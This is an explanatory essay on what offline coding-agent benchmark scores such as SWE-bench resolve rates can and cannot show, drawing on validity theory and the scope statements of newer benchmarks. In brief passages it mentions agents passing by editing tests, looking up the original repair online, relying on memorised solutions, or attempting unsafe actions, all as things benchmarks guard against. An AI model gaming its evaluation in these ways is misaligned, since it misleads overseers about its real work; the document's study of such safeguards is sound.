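# What offline coding-agent benchmark scores can and cannot show

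## How an offline coding-agent benchmark produces a score

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. This software, called the harness (many sources say "scaffold"), consists of tools, prompts, a control loop and limits. A developer asks the agent in ordinary language to, for instance, fix a bug or add a feature, and the agent works on the code until it submits a change.

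Companies that train models and researchers compare coding agents mostly by using offline benchmarks. An offline benchmark is a repeatable test on stored tasks, without live users, colleagues changing the code or a production system. The result is usually a single percentage, and the conclusions it supports depend first on how the benchmark produces it.

### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format that much of the field follows. It is based on how open-source projects handle changes to their code. A project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with its full history. Each saved state in that history is a commit. A user who finds a fault writes an issue describing it. Somebody then proposes a set of edits, called a pull request, and the maintainers (the people responsible for the repository) either merge it or reject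 it. A merged pull request that closes an issue and includes tests provides nearly everything a benchmark task needs: a request, a solution that the maintainers accepted, and a way to check other solutions.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function turns a formula written as text into a SymPy expression. A user reported that `kernS` crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)", because the code tried to read a variable before giving it a value. A developer fixed the bug and added a test, and the maintainers merged both.

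To turn this into a task, the benchmark builders take the repository at the commit just before the fix. Every attempt starts from this same snapshot. The builders separate the pull request's edits to test files from the repair itself, which is called the "gold patch". Then they run the tests from the affected test files twice, first on the broken code and then with the gold patch applied. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests, which check whether a patch has dealt with the request. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken behaviour that already worked. In the SymPy task, the fail-to-pass test runs `kernS` on the formula from the report and compares the output with the correct expression. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

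Most pull requests never become benchmark tasks. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 from 12 Python repositories, but only 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and touched a test file. They then discarded those that would not install or run and those without a fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the snapshot. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the benchmark withholds the human repair and the tests that came with it. In a typical attempt at the SymPy task, the agent might run the lines from the bug report to reproduce the crash, search for the faulty function, edit the code, and run it again. When the agent stops, the harness collects the difference between the edited files and the snapshot. This set of code edits, called the patch, is the only thing the benchmark grades in this format.

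Grading takes place in a clean container, separate from the agent's workspace. A container is a sealed software environment with a particular operating system, language version and set of libraries, and a computer can create identical copies of it. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 500 tasks, uses a clean container because files left in the agent's workspace, or settings the agent changed there, could otherwise affect the result. It also restores every test file to its original state after applying the patch, so an agent cannot pass by editing the tests, and it deletes any repository history from after the snapshot, where an agent could look up the repair.

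The grading program installs the snapshot, adds the test files from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not fit the code, SWE-bench's program tries once to repair the patch's formatting and gives it zero if it still does not fit. A test that is missing from the output counts as failed. The task counts as resolved if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass.

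The benchmark gives no partial credit, so every unsuccessful patch scores zero. Jimenez and colleagues sort these patches only for their own analysis: some repair the fault but break something else, some repair part of it, some change nothing that the tests can detect, and some leave the code worse than before.

### The resolve rate

The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the patch passes all the required tests. With *N* tasks, and *r*ᵢ equal to 1 if the agent resolves task *i* and 0 if it does not:

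resolve rate = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

Every task has the same weight in this sum, regardless of how many lines the human repair took. Many evaluators run each task several times and average the results, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, for example, reports the mean of three attempts per task.

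The score applies to the whole system tested, including the model, harness, settings, and time and compute budget. Leaderboards often list only the model's name, although the harness can change the score substantially.

### What the benchmark holds still, and what it leaves out

The code stays fixed because each attempt starts from the same commit. Keeping the dependencies fixed, meaning the outside libraries the code needs to run, takes more work. Old versions disappear from the internet and installation instructions become outdated, so Chen and colleagues had to rebuild a working environment for each task and save the instructions for building it. They then ran the tests five times and discarded any task whose results varied.

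The wording of the request also stays the same, though benchmarks differ in how much they edit it. SWE-bench uses the original text of the issue and leaves out anything posted after work on the repair began, since later comments might give away the solution. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, human experts rewrite the material into a problem statement and a list of requirements, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. They sometimes add a description of the interface, meaning the names and inputs that other code will rely on. The last fixed element is the tests, which were written before the agent's patch existed.

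Internet access is harder to keep constant. Some set-ups let an agent search the web, where it may easily find the original repair. BeyondSWE's search experiments block the target repository and pages that reveal the solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the FrontierCode benchmark lets agents go online but gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the answer.

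This setup leaves out much of ordinary software work. The agent cannot ask the user who wrote the issue a question about it. No reviewer asks for a second version of the patch, and no colleague merges a conflicting change while the agent is working. The program handles test data rather than customers' records, and a mistake that the tests miss causes no data loss or outage.

Online evaluation includes some of these things. In a shadow run, the agent works on real requests as they arrive, but people still do the actual work and only the evaluators see the agent's output. A live A/B test randomly assigns real users or requests to two versions of a system and compares the outcomes. In a field study, researchers follow developers or teams who use the agent in their normal jobs and measure what happens to their work.

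Public voting also relies on live users, but it measures only which answers they prefer. The website Arena ranks models by the votes of people who do not know which model produced which answer. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese news site IT之家's weekly summary of those rankings, cautions that they reflect subjective preference and not absolute ability.

### From SWE-bench to the benchmarks of autumn 2026

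Before SWE-bench, the usual coding tests posed self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. SWE-bench instead asked models to patch repositories that averaged 438,000 lines. In 2023, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote its patch from those, so the models were hardly agents in today's sense. Claude 2, the best of them, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

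In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They chose the subset after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear requests and unfair tests. At the time, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the subset with the best openly available harness. By February 2026, the top score had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it had flawed tests and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

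No single test has taken its place. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines whether coding benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. It identifies nine coding benchmarks in the reports on three leading models of autumn 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon). Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appeared in all three.

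| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Grading | Reported for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch for 91 open-source repositories | Hand-written tests of the program's behaviour | Astra, Opus, Argon |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks for work at a command line, many of them outside software projects | Automated checks of the outcome | Astra, Opus, Argon |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks by the maintainers of 36 repositories | Tests, other automatic checks and a language model as judge | Astra, Opus |
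| FrontierSWE | 34 tasks, including scientific computing, performance tuning and AI research | Automated checks | Opus, Argon |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 tasks from changes to 41 public and private repositories | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | Opus |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 issues and their pull requests, in nine programming languages | Tests of the repair and of existing behaviour | Opus |
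| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 tasks in the original release, from 17 JavaScript libraries, with images or video | Tests | Opus |
| SWE-Atlas (question-answering part) | 124 questions by experts about existing code | A language model checks the answer against a list of criteria | Astra |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 descriptions of web applications, drafted by a language model and revised by people | An automated browser works through the finished application | Argon |

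The three SWE-bench successors also build tasks from past code changes, but they draw on different code. DeepSWE doesn't use past changes, so there is no earlier public fix that a model could have memorized. Two of the nine benchmarks differ so much in format that "resolve rate" no longer describes their scores. In the question-answering part of SWE-Atlas, the agent returns an explanation. Vibe Code Bench starts from a written description, and its score is the average share of user workflows, such as signing up or placing an order, that work in the finished application.

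FrontierCode also grades a patch, but by stricter criteria. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers list the faults that would make them reject a change. A patch with any of these faults fails the task, even if the program behaves correctly. One check runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. Another looks for changes to files unrelated to the task. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

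Benchmarks also change under the same name, so scores from different versions may come from different tests. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired nineteen and gave agents eight hours for each task. Its maintainers now change the first digit of the version number when users need to run their agents again. Artificial Analysis has since moved to Terminal-Bench 4.1 and to FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks instead of 150.

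Laboratories still announce models with such scores. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### Agent A and its 80%

Suppose a company tests a system called Agent A on 500 tasks in the SWE-bench format. Agent A is a specific model in a specific harness, with fixed settings and a fixed budget, and it makes one attempt at each task. It resolves 400 of the 500, so its resolve rate is 80%.

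The company publishes the figure. People who read it might then believe any of the following, roughly in order of ambition:

1. Agent A would score about 80% again if the company repeated the test.
2. Agent A is better at these tasks than another system with a lower score.
3. The maintainers of the repositories would merge about four in five of its patches.
4. The model inside Agent A is good at software engineering.
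5. Agent A would resolve about 80% of the issues in other repositories, including a company's private code, and would keep doing so as that code changes.
6. Developers who use Agent A get more done, and organisations that buy it deliver better software or deliver it sooner.
7. Agent A can merge its changes to production alone, without a person examining them first.

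## What it takes for a score to support a claim

All seven claims about Agent A start from the fact that its patches passed the required tests on 400 of 500 tasks. Each claim also depends on further assumptions, and the more ambitious claims depend on more of them. Psychologists and educational researchers have long faced this problem with exams and aptitude tests. They treat it as a question of validity, which most of them understand as how far evidence and argument support a particular interpretation or use of a score. For example, exam marks can be good evidence of what pupils learned this year but poor evidence of who will make a good engineer.

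Validity differs from reliability, which is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows how much the two can differ for coding agents. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recorded both the resolve rate and the submit rate, the share of runs in which the agent submitted a patch at all. GPT-5, a 2025 model, submitted a patch in all 250 runs but resolved the task in only 44% of them. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. The failed patches for each of these tasks also resembled each other much more than patches for unrelated tasks did, which suggests that GPT-5 kept misreading the request in the same way.

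The submit rate was therefore highly repeatable but a poor measure of whether the agent fixed bugs. It also ranked the models in the wrong order, since Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted least often (70% of runs) but resolved more than GPT-5 (50%). Mehta concedes that serious leaderboards report resolve rates, but companies that monitor agents in daily use rarely have a trustworthy test for each change and tend to track whether runs finish. The study uses the project's tests to judge correctness, so it doesn't show whether passing them is a good measure.

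### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) gives a procedure for checking such assumptions. Anyone who wants to rely on a score first writes out the whole argument from the test taker's performance to the conclusion or decision, including every assumption. Then they check whether the argument is coherent and the assumptions are plausible. They are validating the proposed interpretation or use of the score, not the test by itself. More ambitious claims need more evidence. Kane does not count an interpretation as valid if nobody has clearly defined it, even if nobody has refuted it.

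The argument usually has four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and use.

Scoring Agent A's 500 patches at 80% relies on the premise that a patch passes the required tests if and only if it does what the issue asked. Supporting this premise requires comparing the tests with the issues, or reading a sample of patches and checking the grading program's results against human judgement. Developers gathered this kind of evidence in 2024 when they screened SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests.

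Generalisation is the step from Agent A's result on one attempt at each of 500 tasks to the average it would reach over many attempts and over other tasks of the same kind. It assumes that these attempts and tasks fairly represent the larger set. Repeated runs and error bars help with the attempts. The assumption is harder to justify for the tasks, because benchmark builders rarely draw them at random. The filters behind the original SWE-bench, for example, removed more than 97% of the pull requests its builders had collected. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that the February 2026 statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar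 questions.

Extrapolation extends a claim beyond the benchmark's kind of task. For Agent A, this might mean a different judge (maintainers deciding whether to merge), a broader quality (skill at software engineering) or different code (a company's private repositories next year). This assumes that whatever makes Agent A succeed on the benchmark will also make it succeed in the new setting. Testing that assumption requires observations from the new setting, such as maintainers' verdicts on the patches or results on the private code, rather than more runs on the benchmark.

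The last link, use, leads from a prediction to an action, such as a rule that any agent scoring above 75% may merge its own changes. This assumes that following the rule gives better results than the alternatives, once the harm from errors is included. Suppose a school uses a readiness test to make low-scoring children wait a year before they start. The school has to show that these children do better after waiting than they would have done by starting on time, not just that low scorers tend to struggle in class. Similarly, a company that stops reviewing Agent A's patches has to compare the results with those it gets when people review them. It also needs to know how much harm the failures do, which the resolve rate doesn't measure, because a harmless slip and a deleted database would each count as one unresolved task.

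The claims that Agent A would score about 80% again and that it beats a lower-scoring system on these tasks need only scoring and generalisation. Claims about maintainers, the model's ability and other repositories also need extrapolation. The claim that developers and organisations get more done is about people who were not part of the benchmark, and a buyer who acts on it also relies on the fourth link, use. Letting Agent A merge to production on its own is itself a use, so it needs the fourth link too.

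Strong evidence for one link does not make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose Agent A scores within a point of 80% on every run, but maintainers would merge only three quarters of the patches that pass and none of those that fail. They would merge about 300 of 500 patches, or 60%, and running the benchmark another hundred times would not reveal the gap between 80% and 60%.

### Constructs, and two ways to mismeasure them

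Extrapolating to "software engineering capability" is especially hard because nobody can observe that capability directly. Measurement theorists call such a quality a construct. Counting the lines in a patch needs little theory, and two people will get the same count. But Berndt and colleagues point out that people with different aims can disagree about the quality of the same code, so anyone who measures code quality has to say what they mean by it and justify the measurement.

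Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. Every normal SWE-bench task contains a real fault, so the resolve rate cannot show whether an agent notices when there is nothing to repair. Mehta tested this by applying the human repair before the agent started and still giving it the old bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, but each of the four models edited it in 60% to 90% of its runs. The resolve rate therefore underrepresents software engineering capability if that capability includes knowing when not to change code.

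Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose an issue asks for a way to read settings from a file, and the original developer wrote a function named `load_config` to do it. If the tests call that function but the issue never mentions its name, an agent that writes equally good code under the name `read_config` fails. Part of the difference between two agents' scores would then come from guessing names. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) object to the SWE-bench format partly because its tests carry over the original developer's choice of functions and inputs. They work for Tessl, a company with its own products for coding agents. Experts add interface descriptions to some SWE-bench Pro tasks, which partly remedies the problem.

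Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the claim. The harness is part of Agent A, so its effect belongs in a score for Agent A, but it distorts that score as a measure of how good the underlying model is.

### What coding benchmarks claim to measure

Berndt and colleagues reviewed the nine benchmarks listed in the previous section to see how well current benchmarks define their constructs. One author, with help from a language model, read the publications that introduced the benchmarks and noted what each benchmark was supposed to measure and which metrics it used. They left FrontierSWE out of this part of the study because its introductory blog post gave too little information.

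Of the remaining eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated their construct. For the other six, the researchers inferred a label from the builders' descriptions of the tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, for example, they chose "software development capability" because its builders wrote that it captures the complexity and diversity of real-world software development.

| Benchmark | Construct | Stated or inferred | Metrics |
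|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering capability | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering capability | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering capability | Inferred | Pass rate; pass rate on sets of written criteria |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development capability | Inferred | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | Coding capability | Inferred | Pass rate; weighted score on written criteria |
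| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug-fixing capability | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line capability | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | Web development capability | Inferred | Share of user workflows that work |

Seven of the eight benchmarks report a task pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the benchmark's acceptance criteria. Only FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas add a second measure, and both base it on written criteria.

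A single pass rate could measure a broad capability well if the tasks and grading covered all of it, but Berndt and colleagues argue that a broad label needs evidence of that coverage. Tests on submitted code may show that an agent can implement a described change, but not necessarily that it can work out requirements, design an architecture, review someone else's code or maintain an existing system. Berndt and colleagues also want to know whether results on different tasks rise and fall together, as they should if one capability lies behind them, and whether scores predict other outcomes the capability should affect.

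Evaluators may rely heavily on pass rates because a machine can compute them easily. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards qualities that are easy for a machine to score, and so towards proxies for what they wanted to know. It recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

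Berndt and colleagues also examined what seven of the benchmarks record about each task, leaving out FrontierCode because its data are not public. Six give the repository's name, four the programming language and two the difficulty. This information matters because earlier studies found that agents succeed less often on complicated repairs and in large repositories. Without these details, a reader who sees an agent score 80% on one benchmark and 60% on another cannot tell whether the second has harder tasks, larger repositories or a different mix of languages.

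The study calls itself preliminary. It did not systematically check how the builders had validated their benchmarks, and it notes that evidence missing from its records may still exist. It found possible threats to validity but did not show that any of the benchmarks was invalid. Its labels are also debatable. It counts FrontierCode's construct as inferred, yet reports that the construct concerns code that a human reviewer would accept for merging, which is more specific than "coding capability". The count of two in eight is best read as a finding about how seldom builders state their constructs explicitly, and labeling a few benchmarks differently would change it.

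### Who answers for a misused score

Suppose the company lets Agent A merge its own changes because of its 80% score, and one of those changes deletes customers' data. Validity theorists disagree on whether the deletion counts against the benchmark's validity.

Samuel Messick's 1989 chapter *Validity* treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take. The consequences of using a test are therefore part of the evidence, but harm counts against validity only when it stems from a fault in the measurement, such as leaving out part of what the test is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation) or letting unrelated factors affect scores (construct-irrelevant variance). If the benchmark's developers had presented it as a test of readiness for production without checking for destructive changes,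 the lost data would expose a gap in the benchmark, and they would share the responsibility. On this view, they also have reason to look into how people use their scores, since a bad outcome may reveal something the tasks left out.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this in a 2004 article, *The Concept of Validity*. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test, and what people do with the results is a separate matter, however serious. The company would be responsible for its decision, and its loss would not change the benchmark's validity.

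This is a demanding standard for benchmark authors. They would have to name an attribute that agents really have to different degrees, and show that it produces the scores, rather than, say, memorised solutions. An author who has not stated a construct has not met the first requirement.

Kane considers consequences when judging how a score is used, but holds that a failed use need not discredit the interpretation it relies on. Agent A might really resolve 80% of such tasks and still be unfit to merge its own work. People must therefore support the claims they make. The authors must provide evidence for the interpretations they propose, and the company must provide evidence for its decision to stop reviewing patches. Cizek goes further in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what scores mean and how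 people use them.

The 80% score alone does not justify the company's decision on any of these accounts, but they differ over how much blame the benchmark's authors deserve. Kane's division of labour suits public benchmarks fairly well, since authors cannot foresee every use but do control how they describe their scores. Its weakness is that authors can claim very little in their paper while running a leaderboard that encourages others to claim much more.

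### Official guidance on reporting

Government bodies have started to turn some of this theory into advice for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators define the construct precisely beforehand and state which aspects the definition leaves out, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. It also recommends that they decide whether to measure an abstract quality or predict a real outcome. Its guide excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of agents, although the Network considers many of the practices relevant to agent evaluations.

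NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers agents. In its January 2026 announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends that evaluators document the construct, the intended use of the results, and whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or by proxy. It also recommends qualifying claims so that they stay within the results' intended scope. For Agent A, a qualified claim might be that this configuration resolved 80% of 500 tasks from open-source projects, with one attempt at each, and that the tasks are a proxy for bug-fixing in general.

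Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the practice on qualified claims and asks NIST to extend it. It proposes that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of reliable capability or treat a gain in accuracy as a gain in reliability. It also proposes that evaluators specify in every claim whether the agent will work alongside a person or act alone. It argues that 90% accuracy may be good enough for an agent working alongside a person but inadequate for one acting alone.

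## How benchmark authors state what their scores do not show

Some benchmark authors include a scope statement, which says what their scores are for and which claims the scores do not support. *BulkPR-Bench*, published in August 2026 by Xiong, Yu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu, states three such limits. The benchmark evaluates the state of repositories, not developers. It is meant for offline evaluation, not for merging code into production unattended. Its scores also do not support claims about developer populations. These limits follow from what the benchmark asks an agent to do.

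### Merging a queue of pull requests

In most coding benchmarks, the agent writes one patch. In BulkPR-Bench, it gets a queue of finished pull requests and must decide which ones to merge, and in what order. Maintainers face this problem when several people change the same project at once. For example, if one pull request renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name, each works alone, but merging both breaks the program.

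Xiong and colleagues froze 18 real repositories in Python, Go and TypeScript and wrote 32 or 33 new pull requests for each, 581 in total. Each pull request fits the frozen code by itself, and the difficulty comes from how they interact. Some conflict, some depend on others, and some work only if a whole group is merged together. A few duplicate or replace another pull request, and a few should never be merged. The rest are unrelated to the others in the queue.

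Xiong and colleagues could not take these queues from project histories, which show only the combinations of pull requests that maintainers tried. An untried combination has to be built and run to know whether it is safe, so they ran every combination within each group of related pull requests and kept a queue only if the code behaved as they had designed it to. A program then computed the largest set that can safely be merged together, such as 22 of the 32 pull requests for attrs, a Python library.

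In the main setting, the agent sees 32 pull requests together with the code and the project's public tests. It submits an ordered list of those to merge, can hold back up to four for a later decision, and rejects the others. The evaluation program then runs the public tests on the merged result and accepts the whole list if they pass or none of it if they fail. A list can therefore be accepted even when it breaks a relation that the public tests cannot detect. These hidden relations make up 12% to 42% of the total, depending on the repository.

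The ranking metric, called the Relational Delivery Score, covers only the pull requests that conflict with or depend on others, or that the agent should reject outright. It divides them into groups of related pull requests and scores each group separately:

group score = number merged / largest number that could safely be merged

A group scores 0 if the agent merges an unsafe combination. If no member of a group is safe to merge, the agent gets full credit for merging none. Suppose a group contains A, B and C, where A and B conflict and C needs A. The best choice is to merge A and C. An agent that merges only A earns half the credit, and one that merges A and B earns none. Neither choice affects its score on the other groups. The final score averages the groups in each run, then the runs on each repository, and then the 18 repositories.

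Xiong and colleagues also report exact completion, a much stricter measure. To meet it, the agent must merge the largest safe set of pull requests from the entire queue, including the unrelated ones, without proposing any merge that fails.

### Limits on claims about people

The phrase "repository states rather than developers" in BulkPR-Bench's scope statement clarifies that rejecting one of the benchmark's pull requests is not a judgement of a contributor's work, though it can look like one because pull requests normally have authors. The researchers wrote all the pull requests for the test, copied no code changes from the projects' histories, and left contributors' names and email addresses out of the release.

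The benchmark does not rate individual developers, nor does it show whether agents manage merge queues better than open-source maintainers as a group. The agents were compared only with five simple scripts, and no maintainers worked through the queues.

The benchmark also cannot show how often developers submit conflicting work, because Xiong and colleagues chose the mix of relations to challenge the agents, not to match real projects. Their pull requests are also smaller than usual, with a median of 20.5 changed lines against 49.3 in a sample of 595 past pull requests from the same repositories. They say their error bars, which come from resampling the 18 repositories, describe these queues and not repositories in general.

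### What the results mean for unattended merging

Six models each made three attempts at every repository, or 54 runs per model, all in the same harness.

| System | Relational Delivery Score | Queues completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.6% | 3 of 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.0% | 2 of 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.9% | 1 of 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.4% | 2 of 54 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47.2% | 0 of 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.9% | 0 of 54 |
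| Best script (tries pull requests in turn, then retries the failures) | 53.1% | 0 of 18 |
| Merging nothing | 19.0% | 0 of 18 |

Of the 324 runs, 226 (69.8%) ended with an unsafe merge, 59 merged nothing, and 12 produced no valid plan. The remaining 27 merged at least one pull request and kept the whole queue safe, and eight of those completed the queue exactly. The score of 66.6% could wrongly suggest an agent that gets two thirds of a queue right and needs only occasional help.

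Every unsafe merge had passed the public tests, because the evaluation program rejects any merge that fails them. A company that let an agent merge whenever the tests passed would therefore have accepted them all. On groups with a relation that the public tests cannot reveal, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 32.4%.

The ranking metric and the whole-queue results differ so much because a single bad group makes a queue unsafe. The 18 queues contain 172 groups, or roughly ten each. As a simplified example, if an agent handled each group correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right in about 35% of queues (0.9¹⁰). If it handled two thirds of the groups correctly, it would get all ten right in fewer than 2% of queues.

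Missing information seems to explain part of the problem. The agents recorded the relations they found, and these records covered 35.2% to 57.7% of the relations that mattered, weighted by importance. The agents almost always respected the relations they had recorded. When the researchers gave them the correct relations for the pull requests they had seen, the models scored 77.5% to 99.1%. Xiong and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a single cause, since the agents also had to choose a set, order it and react to test results.

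The 69.8% is not an estimate of how often these agents would damage a real project, because each queue contains at least 11 relations that the researchers deliberately added, and an ordinary queue might have far fewer. "Unsafe" means only that a merge broke at least one of those relations, and the benchmark does not measure how serious the consequences would be. The results do show that these agents were not dependable on these queues, which is enough to justify the warning against unattended merging.

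Newer models may well do better, but the warning would still apply if the scores were much higher. An agent that completed the queue exactly in all 54 of its runs would have satisfied a fixed set of tests and relations, which Xiong and colleagues distinguish from correctness in production. They also acknowledge that their scoring ignores business value, urgency, the cost of review and the severity of harm.

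### Other authors rule out other claims

*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Oracle, tests agents on machine-learning operations, or MLOps. This is the work of keeping machine-learning systems running once people depend on them, including checking incoming data, retraining models, serving predictions and monitoring the results. The team built 212 tasks from 31 public repositories, using Claude models to help generate them from each repository's contents. A monitoring task, for instance, had to connect to code that already produced predictions or metrics.

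For every task, their pipeline produced a correct solution and a plausible but faulty one, such as a release check that can never fail. It then wrote tests to tell the two apart. The researchers accepted a task only if the correct solution passed all the tests and the faulty one failed at least one fail-to-pass test for the intended reason. Annotators examined ten randomly chosen tasks and judged that the tests captured the stated requirements in nine of them.

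The best of the six systems, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 31.2% of the tasks but passed 68.7% of the individual tests, so many patches were partly right. The same model completed 16.9% of the tasks in a simpler harness. In their ethics section, Tran and colleagues warn that success on the benchmark does not show readiness for autonomous deployment without human review, because patches can be incomplete or unsafe outside the test environment. Unlike the BulkPR-Bench wording, which limits what the benchmark is for, this warning rules out a conclusion about the agent, however high it scores.

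Their limitations section gives more reasons for the warning. The repositories are open-source projects, not commercial systems in service. The generated tasks may be more explicit and self-contained than real requests, and no finite set of tests can cover every workload, kind of data or operational failure. Because one family of models helped generate the tasks, the tests might suit some agents better than others, although the winning system used a model from a different family.

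Tasks can also come from people's actual work with agents. For *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 anonymised records of coding-agent use from June and July 2026 and selected 129 requests. They reconstructed the files and software each person had at the start, gave the requests to other agents, and had a language model grade the results on 11 qualities.

Shi and colleagues say their scores measure the quality of what agents produced in this setting, not the ability of individual developers. They add that nobody should use their published materials to identify or profile the original users. They also say the scores don't represent universal user preferences, because the requests came from a particular group of users, and experts chose how much weight to give each quality. Accuracy makes up half of the total and user experience 15%, but other users might care more about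 the experience.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce ImpasseBench, which places obstacles in coding tasks and records how agents respond, including whether they try certain unsafe actions. The researchers warn that finding no violations is not evidence that an agent is safe to deploy, because their checks cover only specific, observable behaviours and an agent could cause harm in ways nobody thought to check.

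These papers mostly rule out the claim that their own benchmark might tempt readers to make. MLOps-Bench addresses deployment because it covers systems in service, and Trace2Eval addresses developers' ability because it uses records of real people. The statements are therefore useful but incomplete. For example, Trace2Eval's ethics statement does not mention unattended deployment, but that does not mean its scores support such use, because on Kane's account a claim needs positive evidence.

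### Sorting claims by their evidence

A scope statement is more informative when it lists both the claims that the evidence supports and those it does not. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) includes a table that lists both. The study, at the company Faros AI, tests a method for grading patches, not a particular agent.

The method is for projects without usable tests. An agent reads the repository and writes a checklist of requirements for the task, giving more weight to the important ones. A language model then reads a patch without running it and marks whether it meets each requirement. The score is the weighted share of requirements met. Gerek and colleagues compared these scores with test results for 7,291 patches that 15 systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified.

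The first two columns below follow their table, and the third gives the main evidence from the rest of their paper.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated grading with the same checklist gives similar scores | Supported | Average correlation of 0.985 between repeats; scores vary more when the agent writes a new checklist |
| Patches that pass the tests score above patches that fail, within the same task | Supported | True for about 83% of such pairs on average, counting ties as half |
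| Ranking systems by their failed patches agrees with ranking them by resolve rate | Supported for 15 systems on one benchmark | Rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 means identical rankings |
| The separation of passing from failing patches does not depend on remembering the original repair | Partly supported | It also holds for patches unlike the original repair, but the models may still have seen the repairs in training |
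| The requirements are legitimate and complete, and the verdicts on them are correct | Partly supported | Individual cases only |
| Scores measure how far a patch meets the requirements, beyond agreeing with the tests | Not established | Pass-or-fail results cannot show whether 0.7 is closer to the truth than 0.6 |
| A patch builds and runs | Not assessed | The grading model never runs the code |
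| The results hold for other languages, benchmarks and grading models | Not established | One benchmark, all in Python, and one combination of models |

The table separates claims that the study left unsettled from one it did not examine. One patch for Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. Someone who saw only the score might assume that the patch ran, and the table includes a warning against that assumption.

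The table also exposes a gap between the evidence and the method's main purpose. Gerek and colleagues want teams to use the method to compare agents on their own repositories, which may be in other languages and contain larger changes. But they list as not established the claim that the results carry over to such repositories, so they write only that their scores "could support these comparisons". Readers can find this gap quickly because the table names the missing evidence, which a general warning not to overinterpret the results would not do.

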